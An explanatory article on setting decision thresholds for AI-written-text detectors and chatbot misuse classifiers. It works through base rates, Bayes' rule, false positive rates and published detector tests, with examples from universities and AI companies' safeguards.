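# Choosing decision thresholds for AI misuse classifiers when false accusations are costly

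## What these classifiers do and what a threshold decides

An AI misuse classifier is a program that gives a numerical score to a text, a request or the record of an account. The higher the score, the more the input resembles misuse. Schools, universities and academic conferences use these classifiers to look for text written by a language model when the rules required a person to write it. AI companies run them on their own chatbots' traffic to look for people who want help with fraud, hacking, weapons or violence. In both settings, someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which a given action follows. Where people weigh other evidence alongside the score, the threshold is a probability of guilt instead. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but puts more innocent people under suspicion.

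*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a hypothetical biology student whose homework essay is fluent and suspiciously tidy. The instructor pastes it into an AI-text detector, which returns "98% AI-generated". If the assignment prohibited AI help, that result is close to an accusation of cheating.

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, flagged an account. Staff reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it for breaking the usage policy. The company considered telling the police but decided against it because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The account's owner later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these events in a letter to the Canadian minister for AI.

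### What goes in and what comes out

The instructor's detector works only from the finished essay, whereas a company can examine the request, the model's reply, any images and earlier conversations. OpenAI offers outside developers a free moderation model that scores a piece of text or an image from 0 to 1 in each of several categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence, and also returns a true-or-false flag. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, builds its classifiers from Claude itself, using special prompts or extra training. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), it can run several at once, each checking for one type of harm.

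Some misuse doesn't show in any single message. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method for detecting it, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for misuse across the whole account, such as an automated influence operation.

A classifier's score often isn't a probability, even though it looks like one. As Schnell points out, "98%" could be a percentile against some reference collection, an estimate of how many sentences look AI-written, a similarity measure, or a raw model output converted to a percentage. The scale can also change over time. OpenAI warns developers that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating as it upgrades the model.

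A detector's score means little on its own. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran four detectors on 1,992 human-written passages and on AI-written counterparts, and worked out which threshold best separated the two groups in each genre. For Pangram, a commercial detector, the best threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for extracts from novels. Part of that gap is probably an accident, because when a detector separates the groups almost perfectly, hardly any scores fall in the middle and many thresholds work about equally well. Still, someone who saw only a score of 0.5 could not tell whether it was high.

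### A thousand cases

As an invented example, suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector with a threshold of 70 out of 100. Suppose also that someone knows exactly which 100 essays broke the rules, though this never happens in practice.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The 18 innocent cases that the classifier flags are false positives, and the 20 cases of misuse that it misses are false negatives. The other statistical terms are fractions calculated from the numbers in the table.

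| Term | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of misuse among all cases, before anyone sees a score | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| False positive rate | Share of innocent cases that the classifier flags | 18 / 900 = 2% |
| True positive rate | Share of misuse cases that the classifier flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that really are misuse | 80 / 98 = 82% |
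| Likelihood ratio | How many times more probable the evidence (here, a flag) is if the person is guilty than if innocent | 80% / 2% = 40 |

Research papers often call the true positive rate "sensitivity". They call the share of innocent cases left alone (98% here) "specificity", and the share of misuse that gets missed (20%) the "false negative rate". Jabarian and Imas write *s* for the score, τ for the threshold, *y* = 1 for an AI-written text and *y* = 0 for a human one, which gives:

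FPR(τ) = Pr[*s* ≥ τ | *y* = 0]

FNR(τ) = Pr[*s* < τ | *y* = 1]

The vertical bar means "given that". Both rates depend on τ, so an error rate quoted without its threshold is close to useless.

A 2% false positive rate means that the detector flags 2% of honest students, not that 2% of the accused are innocent. In the table, honest students wrote 18 of the 98 flagged essays, so 18% of the accused are innocent. Calculating that share with Bayes' rule requires the false positive rate, the true positive rate and the base rate. The base rate is a fact about the students, which nobody can determine by examining the detector.

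### Moving the threshold

Here are the same 1,000 essays sorted by score. Each mark stands for about 2% of its group, rounded up, and the number beside the marks shows how many essays there are.

```
Score     Innocent (900)              Misuse (100)
0-9       ################## 310      0
10-19     ############## 235          0
20-29     ######### 150               # 1
30-39     ##### 90                    # 2
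40-49     ### 52                      ## 3
50-59     ## 30                       ### 5
60-69     # 15                        ##### 9
- - - - - - - - - threshold: 70 - - - - - - - - - - -
70-79     # 10                        ######## 15
80-89     # 6                         ############# 25
90-100    # 2                         #################### 40
```

Raising the threshold to 90 reduces the number of innocent students flagged from 18 to 2, but increases the number of rule-breakers missed from 20 to 60 out of 100. Lowering it to 50 reduces the misses to 6, but increases the number of innocent students flagged to 63. Every threshold produces some errors because some honest and dishonest essays get the same scores.

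The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. The harm ratio is the harm of one false positive divided by the harm of one false negative, for a given action. Raising the threshold from 70 to 80 spares 10 innocent students but misses 15 more rule-breakers, so it is worthwhile if the harm ratio is above 1.5. Raising it from 80 to 90 spares only 6 more students and misses another 25 rule-breakers, so it is worthwhile only if the ratio is above about 4.2.

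An institution that can't put numbers on those harms can instead set a policy cap, a maximum false positive rate chosen in advance. Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* describes Jabarian and Imas's procedure. The institution chooses the cap, derives the cutoff score from it, then checks whether the share of AI text the detector misses is tolerable. With a cap of 1%, the university above would move its threshold to 80, where the detector flags 8 of the 900 human-written essays and catches 65 of the 100 AI-written ones.

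*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) applies the same idea to scientific abstracts. Its thresholds come from 30,925 human-written abstracts that no detector had seen in training, and each one sits at the 99th percentile of those scores, so that 1% of human abstracts land above it. The study also pooled 23 detectors, flagging an abstract if any one of them fired. A cap on each detector is not a cap on the group. If 23 detectors each erred 1% of the time and did so independently, about a fifth of human abstracts would draw a flag. (Detectors tend to stumble over the same texts, so the real figure should be lower.)

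With real detectors, a stricter threshold can miss more AI text without noticeably reducing false positives. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports results for abstracts from 2023 to 2025 at a range of thresholds. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the share of AI rewrites it missed from 10.5% to 13.5%. The share of unmodified originals it flagged stayed at about 15%, and the share of lightly AI-edited originals at about 80%. Some of the originals may have been written with AI, so the 15% isn't a clean false positive rate.

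Sometimes the choice of which labels count as a flag matters more than the confidence threshold. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT came out, so any AI flag was almost certainly wrong. One detector, GPTZero, can label an essay "mixed" as well as "AI". Counting "mixed" as AI use and also lowering the required confidence raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold.

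### Why some error remains

There is a floor under all this, and Schnell derives it from standard decision theory. Assume that human and AI texts are equally common, and that an ideal detector knows, for every possible text *x*, the probability P_H(*x*) that the human source produces it and the probability P_A(*x*) that the AI source does. The best it can do is name the likelier source. It then goes wrong whenever the less likely source was the true one, and adding that up over all texts gives its average error:

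R = ½ Σ min{P_H(*x*), P_A(*x*)}

The sum is the overlap between the two distributions. In the invented example, which uses ten score bands in place of texts, the overlap is 13%, so the lowest possible average of the two error rates is 6.5%. Only a threshold of 50 reaches that minimum, flagging 7% of innocent essays and missing 6% of guilty ones.

Reducing both errors together requires shrinking the overlap, which a better classifier can do by using information in the text that a crude score discards. On the same set of Amazon reviews, Jabarian and Imas found that RoBERTa, an open-source detector, flagged 31% of the human reviews and missed between 26% and 51% of the AI ones, depending on which model had written them. Pangram did better on both counts, flagging 0.5% of the human reviews and missing no more than 0.5% of the AI ones. The detectors were tested on text from 2025 language models,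 so the exact figures will have aged.

Once a classifier has extracted all the information in a text, only more evidence can improve its judgment. A longer text can't make the best possible classifier worse, as Schnell notes, but it may not help much. Evidence from outside the text, such as drafts, a conversation with the student, or the history of an account, may help more. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message to a chatbot can seem harmless by itself but be part of a worrying pattern across several conversations.

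### Flags, findings and sanctions

A flag means that a classifier's score has crossed the threshold. A finding is someone's conclusion that misuse occurred, and a sanction is the penalty that follows. The distinction matters because a flag can be accurate about the content even when nobody has done anything wrong. In OpenAI's guide to its moderation model, a still from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. A chatbot's refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful activity it is refusing to help with. The guide tells developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

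OpenAI's process for violent content has all three steps. After an automated flag, trained staff read the surrounding conversation and can dismiss the case, escalate it for closer review or find a violation. OpenAI bans the user if the violation is serious enough, and the user can appeal.

The actions a score can trigger differ greatly in how they affect an innocent person, and each can have its own threshold. Blocking one request is the mildest. It usually happens within seconds and without any conclusion about the user, and companies may deliberately block some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin. A first flag need not affect the user at all. In Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a check that takes little compute screens all traffic using the model's internal activity and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

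Opening an inquiry is a more serious step, which means a meeting with the instructor for a student or a review for an account. A university could reasonably talk to every student whose essay scored above 70 and still require far stronger evidence before failing one of them. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be.

Suspending an account takes away the whole service, and companies put intermediate steps before it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), accounts that reach defined risk levels for biological or cyber misuse may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then add monitoring, block more of the account's requests, restrict access to the riskiest capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the severity of the violation and any earlier violations among the factors in choosing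 an action.

The threshold can also depend on the user's history. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* explains that the company may make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules, and undo this after a period with few or no violations. The same request might then be flagged from one account but not from another. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, so even small error rates matter. The reasons for these bans included harmful use and breaches of its rules on where the service is available.

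At the top of the ladder is a report to the police. The threshold there isn't a score at all. It is a description, "imminent and credible risk", that people apply to a case. Since the June 2025 ban, OpenAI has loosened its criteria, so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O’Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would report the Tumbler Ridge account if it found it today. The evidence in the account is the same, and a different threshold gives a different action. (The letter has no estimate of how many harmless users the looser criteria would send to the police.)

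Schools and companies also accuse people of different things. A school accuses a student of using AI at all, or of using it more than the rules allowed, and the dispute is over who wrote the words. A company already knows the user used AI, because the conversation took place on its own service. It accuses the user of using AI for harm, and the doubt is mostly about purpose, because a poisoner and a toxicologist can send exactly the same question.

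## How likely a flagged person is to be guilty

At the invented university, 82% of flags were correct, but that figure depends on the 10% base rate. Suppose a second university uses the same detector at the same threshold, but only 10 of its 1,000 essays break the rules. The detector flags 8 of those 10 and about 20 of the 990 innocent ones. Because there are fewer guilty essays to flag, only about 29% of flags there are correct, even though the detector is no worse than before.

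### Bayes' rule in odds form

This calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it's false. For example, a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Odds of *a* to *b* convert to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Write *G* for guilty, *I* for innocent and *E* for the evidence. There are two ways to calculate the probability that a person is guilty and the evidence also turns up, and they must agree:

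Pr[*G*] × Pr[*E* | *G*] = Pr[*E*] × Pr[*G* | *E*]

The same holds for an innocent person:

Pr[*I*] × Pr[*E* | *I*] = Pr[*E*] × Pr[*I* | *E*]

Dividing the top equation by the bottom one cancels Pr[*E*] and leaves Bayes' rule:

Pr[*G* | *E*] / Pr[*I* | *E*] = (Pr[*G*] / Pr[*I*]) × (Pr[*E* | *G*] / Pr[*E* | *I*])

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of guilt before anyone sees the score, and usually come from the base rate. The posterior odds are the odds of guilt once the score is known.

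### Essays and accounts

If a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90% / 1% = 90. Here are the detector's results on 10,000 essays at two base rates.

| | 10% AI-written | 1% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI-written and flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Human-written essays | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Human-written and flagged | 90 | 99 |
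| Positive predictive value | 900 / 990 = 91% | 90 / 189 = 48% |

The odds that a flagged person is guilty are 1/9 × 90, or 10 to 1, in the left column. In the right column they are 1/99 × 90, or 90 to 99, which is slightly less than even.

Serious misuse of a chatbot is probably much rarer than AI-written homework. If 100 of an AI company's one million accounts belonged to serious misusers, a classifier with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 95 misusers and about 1,000 innocent people. About 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to misusers. The likelihood ratio is 950, more than ten times the essay detector's, but the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 9,999. For half the flags to be right at the same true positive rate, the classifier could flag no more than about one in 10,500 innocent accounts.

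The flag is still useful. It raises the probability that an account is guilty from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12, and cuts the number of accounts to review from a million to 1,095. That justifies reviewing the flagged accounts but not banning them all, since most are innocent.

A flag also doesn't show how far a score is above the threshold. At the invented university, 15 of the 25 essays that scored from 70 to 79 broke the rules (60%), compared with 40 of the 42 that scored 90 or more (95%). An instructor who knows only that an essay was flagged can't tell these cases apart.

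Even a calibrated score can be wrong for a new population. Schnell notes that calibrating a detector on equal numbers of human and AI texts doesn't make its probabilities right for a classroom where AI texts are rarer. The odds form can be used to correct them. Suppose a score of 98% was right for a collection that was half AI-written. The prior odds there were 1 to 1 and the posterior odds 49 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 49. In a class where 10% of essays are AI-written, the same score means an 84% chance that the essay is AI-written, and in a class where 1% are, it means a 33% chance.

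### Reading a 1% false positive rate as 99% guilt

A false positive rate of 1% means that a detector flags 1% of honest students. People often misread it as the share of flagged students who are honest, and conclude that a flagged student is 99% likely to have cheated. With the essay detector above, that conclusion would be correct only if about 52% of all essays were AI-written.

Psychologists met this problem long before chatbots, in tests that sorted patients by diagnosis. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, held such tests to a simple standard: using the test should produce more correct decisions than going by the base rate alone. Where 1% of essays are AI-written, an instructor who assumes that every student is honest makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 essays. One who believes every flag makes 109, made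 up of 10 misses and 99 false accusations. For the accounts, the comparison is 100 mistakes against 1,005. In general, believing the flags reduces the number of mistakes only if the positive predictive value is above 50%. (Counting mistakes this way treats a false accusation and a miss as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes, so it's only a rough test.)

The same difficulty arose in computer security with intrusion detectors, programs that search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical example, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

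Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users and a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in 10 records each. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Catching only 70% of intrusions at that rate would reduce the share of real alarms to 58%, but catching all of them with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%. When misuse is rare, the false positive rate affects this share far more than the true positive rate does. In the accounts example, catching all 100 misusers instead of 95 leaves the positive predictive value at 9%, but halving the false positive rate raises it to 16%.

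Axelsson also worried about the people who answer the alarms. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. A reviewer who gets ten innocent accounts for every guilty one may start clearing them all, in which case the false positives also cause misses.

A detector with no false positives in testing can be misread in the same way. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, ran a fraud detector on 234 cases. It caught 85% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, but there were so few harmless cases that the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3.2%. Using the pessimistic end of both error estimates, *SITO* reports a positive predictive value of 72.7% at a base rate of 10%, but only 19.5% at a base rate of 1%, where about four in five flags would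 be wrong.

### Estimating the base rate from the flags

Even a correct count of false flags is hard to interpret without a base rate. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* describes how Vanderbilt University judged an AI detector from Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism checks to schools. Turnitin reported a false positive rate of about 1%. Vanderbilt had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in the previous year, so it expected about 750 wrong flags, and it switched the detector off. How often a flag would have been wrong depends on how many of the papers were AI-written. Assuming a true positive rate of 90%, the detector would have produced 6,750 correct flags and 675 wrong ones if 10% of the papers were AI-written, but 675 correct flags and about 740 wrong ones if 1% were.

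It's tempting to use the share of flagged essays as the base rate. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that this is a bad estimate, because the flags include false positives and leave out the misses, and they worked out a correction. Write *f* for the flagged share, *b* for the base rate, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The flagged share has two parts:

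*f* = TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)

Solving for *b* gives:

*b* = (*f* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the essay detector flags 990 of 10,000 essays, *f* is 9.9% and the estimate is 8.9 / 89, or 10%. If it flags 189, the estimate is 0.89 / 89, or 1%. Both estimates are exactly right, but only because the calculation used the true error rates. The next table shows how the estimates change when the assumed false positive rate is slightly off.

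| Assumed false positive rate | Estimate from 990 flags | Estimate from 189 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.5% | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 9.0% | −0.1% |

An error in the assumed false positive rate hardly matters when misuse is common. But when the base rate is close to the false positive rate, the estimated number of misusers depends almost entirely on that assumption, which nobody can check to within half a percentage point. This makes the estimate useless for the million accounts with 1,095 flags, where assuming a false positive rate of 0.09% gives about 205 misusers and assuming 0.11% gives a negative number.

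The same problem occurs with real medical data. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues estimate what share of pregnant women in an East African survey had HIV. Of 225 women who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's false positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. Edwards and colleagues point out that the correction also requires the test's error rates to be the same in the survey as in the validation study. Similarly, a university that uses a vendor's false positive rate is assuming that its students write like the people in the vendor's test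 sample.

### Asking students instead

Surveys avoid the detector altogether. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, report on 1,054 full-time British undergraduates polled in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a UK think tank. The answers depend heavily on what counts as using AI:

- 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work in some way, most often to have a concept explained.
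- 25% had generated text and edited it before putting it into assessed work.
- 12% had put AI-generated text straight into assessed work, up from 8% in the 2025 survey and 3% in 2024.

The 94% includes uses that many universities allow or even require, so it isn't an estimate of misuse. The 12% is closer to what a detector is meant to catch, but it is the share of students who have *ever* pasted AI text into their work, not the share of essays that contain it. If those students did it in one essay out of ten, about 1.2% of essays contain pasted AI text, and a flag from the essay detector above would be right 52% of the time. If they did it in half their essays, 6% of essays contain it, and a flag would be right 85% of the time. Treating the 12% as a share of essays would give 92%.

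The survey also relies on students admitting to something that could get them into trouble, so the true figure may be higher. And a national average may not fit a particular course or assignment. (Whether it's fair to hold classmates' habits against a student at all is a legal and moral question that the arithmetic leaves open.)

### What AI companies' flag rates reveal

AI companies sometimes publish what share of their traffic a safeguard affects. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The classifier system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses 0.05% of production traffic. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that its restrictions on using Fable 5 to develop frontier AI would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

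None of these is a misuse rate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many legitimate users would have their questions sent to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier that cut those diversions by about 85% in testing. The drop came from changing which queries the classifier flags and did not require any fall in attempted misuse.

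The flag rate *f* limits how high the base rate and the false positive rate can be. Since *f* is at least the true positive rate (TPR) times the base rate, the base rate is at most *f* / TPR. If the system that refuses 0.05% of traffic catches at least half of all harmful requests, then at most 0.1% of requests are harmful. Its false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, because every false positive is a flag. But the share of flagged requests that are harmful, which is what a wrongly refused user would care about, could still be anything from nearly none to all.

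*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for harm right after it responds. On Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The likelihood ratios are therefore about 78 and 94. Even with the higher ratio, fewer than 1% of flagged conversations would be high-priority if only one in 10,000 of all conversations were. The likelihood ratios measure agreement with another classifier, so the ratios for actual harm may differ. Zhang and colleagues use the method as one layer among several, and each assessment includes a priority score for human review.

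### Forty essays by one student

So far the detector has examined each person once, but a student may submit 40 essays over a degree. An honest student has a 99% chance of getting through each check. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through all 40 is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one false flag. Among 10,000 honest students, the flags would fall like this:

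| False flags over 40 essays | Honest students |
|---|---|
| None | 6,690 |
| One | 2,703 |
| Two | 532 |
| Three or more | 75 |

A university that opened an inquiry after every flag would investigate a third of its honest students before they graduated.

Innocent chatbot users can be even more likely to be flagged. In the accounts example, the 0.1% false positive rate applied to a whole account. If it applied to each conversation instead, an innocent person with 1,000 conversations a year would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once that year. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per message, per conversation or per account.

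The errors probably aren't independent, though. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays by non-native English speakers. The average false positive rate was 61.3%. If the detectors had erred independently, all seven would have flagged at most about three of the same essays, but they all flagged 18. Those 18 had unusually predictable wording, which several early detectors took as a sign of AI. The detectors are old, but writers with a plain, predictable style use it in essay after essay, so the same people are likely to be falsely flagged repeatedly.

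In the extreme case, 100 of the 10,000 honest students would get a false flag on every essay and the other 9,900 would never get one. The false positive rate per essay would still be 1%, but the chance that a randomly chosen honest student ever gets a flag would fall from 33% to 1%. Each of the 100 flagged students would face 40 accusations.

### When the same person gets a second flag

Two flags on the same student are strong evidence of guilt if the detector's errors are independent. Suppose 10,000 students each submit two essays, and 100 of them use AI for both. The detector flags both essays for 81 of those 100. With independent errors, it also flags both for about one of the 9,900 honest students, so a student with two flags is about 99% likely to be guilty.

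Now suppose that 99 of the honest students write in a style that the detector flags half the time, and that it flags the other honest students' essays only 0.5% of the time. The overall false positive rate is still about 1%, but about 25 honest students now get two flags. The probability of guilt after two flags falls to 81 / 106, or 76%. The second flag has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, compared with 90 if the flags were independent. Running the same detector again on the same essay adds no information if it gives the same score each time.

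The strength of two flags as evidence also depends on how many essays were checked. Multiplying 90 by 90 gives a likelihood ratio of 8,100, which is correct for a student who submitted two essays and, if guilty, used AI for both. The ratio is much lower for a student who submitted 40 essays. Even with independent errors, about 5% of honest students would get exactly two flags, compared with about 60% of students who used AI for exactly two essays, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 11. If one student in ten had used AI for two essays and everyone else were honest, a student with exactly two flags would be only 56% likely to be guilty. An accuser who doesn't mention the 38 unflagged essays therefore makes the case look much stronger than it is.

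*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses a similar problem in network security. Hackers are so rare among users that someone who sets off one alarm may still be more likely innocent than guilty. Acting on every alarm takes a lot of resources, and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless, so the paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Waiting helps if later alarms bring new information. But a security researcher whose work sets off a misuse classifier today will probably set it off again tomorrow, so ten flags may reveal little more than the person's job. Asking who employs them could settle the matter faster than waiting for more flags.

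## Measuring how often innocent people are flagged

The calculations so far used an assumed false positive rate. A tester can measure the rate by running a detector on texts known to be innocent and counting how many it flags. For AI writing detectors, the easiest such texts to find are those written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Flags from live use can't be used to calculate the false positive rate, because nobody knows for certain which of this term's essays involved AI misuse. The Oxford e-Research Centre quotes a 2026 analysis by Bassett and colleagues: "False positives are indistinguishable from genuine cases."

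### Epoch AI's test of three detectors

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Its sample of human writing was 495 passages of about 500 words each, five from each of 99 well-known authors, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. A coding agent chose the authors, copied the passages from pre-2022 sources and checked each copy against its source.

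For the AI sample, Epoch showed a language model five passages by one of the authors and asked for a new piece in the same style. It then used a short prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", to ask the same model for a piece on the same topic. Three models did this for all 99 authors, producing 297 imitations and 297 plain pieces.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
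| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (3.8%) |
| Plain AI pieces missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Style imitations missed, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Imitations of scientists missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Originality.ai flagged about 10% of the human-written fiction passages, which accounted for 16 of its 19 false positives. Pangram did worst on Gemini's imitations of scientists, missing 16 of 33. Epoch counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

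Imitating someone's writing takes little effort and needs only five samples. Epoch didn't test paraphrasing tools or editing by hand, so the miss rates could be higher for a determined cheat.

### What zero errors in 495 proves

As with the fraud detector in *SITO*, a detector that produces no false positives in a test can still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the passages are independent, the chance of seeing no flags in *n* passages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detector with a true rate of 0.3% would have a 23% chance of flagging none of 495 passages.

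The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives the highest rate that survives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 495 passages this is 0.6%. (Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer.) Solving for *n* instead gives the number of passages needed to certify a rate:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

| Innocent texts tested, with no flags | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
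|---|---|
| 99 | 3.0% |
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 495 | 0.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The second row matches a study that Do mentions, in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments. That result can't rule out a false positive rate almost twice the 1% that led Vanderbilt to switch Turnitin off. A single false flag raises the number of texts a tester needs to certify a 1% rate to 473.

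Epoch points out that its passages aren't independent, because each author supplied five. If a detector flagged either all of an author's passages or none of them, the test would contain only 99 independent observations, and the highest plausible rate would rise to 3%. The truth is probably somewhere between this extreme and full independence. With *m* passages per author and a correlation of *r* between them, *n* passages are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 would make Epoch's 495 passages equivalent to 165, and the highest plausible rate would be 1.8%.

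*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* tested Pangram on a much larger sample, 5,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. Pangram flagged one, a rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval 0.0005% to 0.11%).

Famous authors and PNAS contributors aren't typical students, though, and published text may have been in a detector's training data, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is. Essays from a private admissions file partly avoid both problems. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Pangram's "AI" label was wrong for at most 0.1% of pre-ChatGPT essays in any year. When "mixed" labels also counted as flags, the rate rose to between 1.4% and 2.8%. Applicants submitted several essays each, so between 6.3% and 11.9% of them would have had at least one false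 flag. On Epoch's 495 human passages, Pangram never returned "mixed". Epoch used a later version of Pangram, which may explain some of the difference, but a school that treats "mixed" as grounds for suspicion shouldn't rely on a test of professional writers.

### When a measured rate stops applying

A detector can score well on a benchmark by learning the quirks of its texts. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on measurable features of writing, such as vocabulary and repetition. The detectors did well on text like their training data but much worse on other kinds of text and on text from other AI models. The features that mattered most also differed between the two benchmarks, which suggests that neither detector had found a general mark of machine writing.

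The measured rate also depends on when the texts were written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the August 2026 study of edited abstracts, used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. At a threshold of 0.5, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Among the 336 from 2023 to 2025, GPTZero flagged 8.9% and Pangram flagged about 15%, as mentioned earlier. Pangram's rate ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology.

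The study links high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, and warns of more flags outside the sciences. But theologians used long words in 2014 too, and neither detector flagged any of the 74 older theology abstracts. It seems more likely that many recent authors used AI to draft or polish their text. Alternatively, people's own prose may have drifted towards the style of chatbots. If so, old text is becoming less representative of what honest people write now, and tests on it will understate the false positive rate.

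The same study had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrite every abstract in three ways, then measured how often the detectors flagged the rewrites. For the lightest version, the prompt contained only the abstract and a request to improve the prose.

| Abstracts the model had polished | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| From 2013–15 | 64% | 38% |
| From 2023–25 | 80% | 49% |

The request didn't limit the model to fixing grammar. These flags are correct if a school forbids AI rewriting, but they are false positives if it allows students to polish their own work with AI. Suppose that a fifth of the honest students at a school that allows this polish their essays this way, and that Pangram flags 64% of those essays and none of the others. Its false positive rate at that school would be about 13%, even though it might pass Epoch's test perfectly.

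By contrast, each detector flagged 4% or less of the study's rewrites after they had gone through Undetectable AI, a "humaniser" that rewords text to evade detectors. A student who openly uses AI to polish an essay is therefore more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it.

New language models mostly affect how often detectors miss AI-written text. The October 2026 turnover study had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 of its PNAS abstracts. Each model reduced an abstract to bullet points and wrote a new abstract from them. The study then trained its own detectors, each with the 1% cap described earlier.

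A detector trained on a model's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models still caught more than 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, but they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models in the study also did poorly on an older one, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. The more the vocabularies of two models differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other.

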